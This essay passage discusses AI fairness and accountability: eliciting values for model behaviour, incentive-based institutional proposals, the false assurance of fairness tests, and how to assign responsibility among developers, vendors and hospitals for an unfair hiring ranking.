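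Moral Graph Elicitation uses a language model to interview people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, rather than collecting slogans. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value hadn't won. This is encouraging evidence that people would accept the procedure, but it doesn't show that a company would follow the result if doing so cost money.

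Edelman and colleagues' proposals for institutions address that problem more directly. For example, an intermediary could negotiate for thousands of customers and pay an AI company according to how much their lives improve. Similarly, hospitals could pay the vendor according to how many new nurses are still content in the job after a year. This would change the vendor's incentives without changing the model, but somebody would have to measure contentment in a way the vendor couldn't manipulate. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models of value are still mostly theoretical.

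### False assurance and missing culprits

A test of the model can do harm if people think it covers more than it does. A hospital that reads "passed fairness evaluation" in a brochure may decide not to monitor its recruiters, and would then miss the difference between 27 interviews and 18. Better model tests can't remove this danger, because the gap arises after the assistant has finished its work. The developer can reduce the danger by stating which tasks and settings the test covered, and the hospital can reduce it by treating the result as a reason to start its own checks.

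Those who look at the whole system face the opposite problem. If the recruiters, the vendor, the model and the hospital's rules all contributed to an unfair rejection, the people and organizations involved can blame one another. Chen and Metcalf note that some technologists have arguably used the word "sociotechnical" to dismiss difficulties they consider outside an engineer's job. Chen and Metcalf respond that the approach should widen responsibility, making developers, deployers and regulators all accountable for how a technology fits into people's lives. But an applicant who wants a decision reversed still needs to know which of them to ask.

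Blame may also fall on whoever was closest to the decision. Dobbe uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the hospital, that person might be a recruiter who followed the ranking because colleagues expected it and who had no way to check it. Dobbe argues that once developers can foresee a malfunction, those who develop or deploy the system are responsible for preventing harm, not untrained users.

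That suggests holding each party responsible for the problems it could have discovered and acted on. Nobody would have to work out what share of the rejection each party caused, which may be impossible if the causes interact. The developer would answer for concealing that names affected the model's ratings, the vendor for never testing the assistant on nursing applications, and the hospital for letting its recruiters punish disagreement. Each could be fully responsible for its own failure. The vendor would also have to look for applicants rejected by all ten hospitals, since only it serves them all. If the hospitals used products from several vendors that shared one model, only a regulator with access to all their records could do this.
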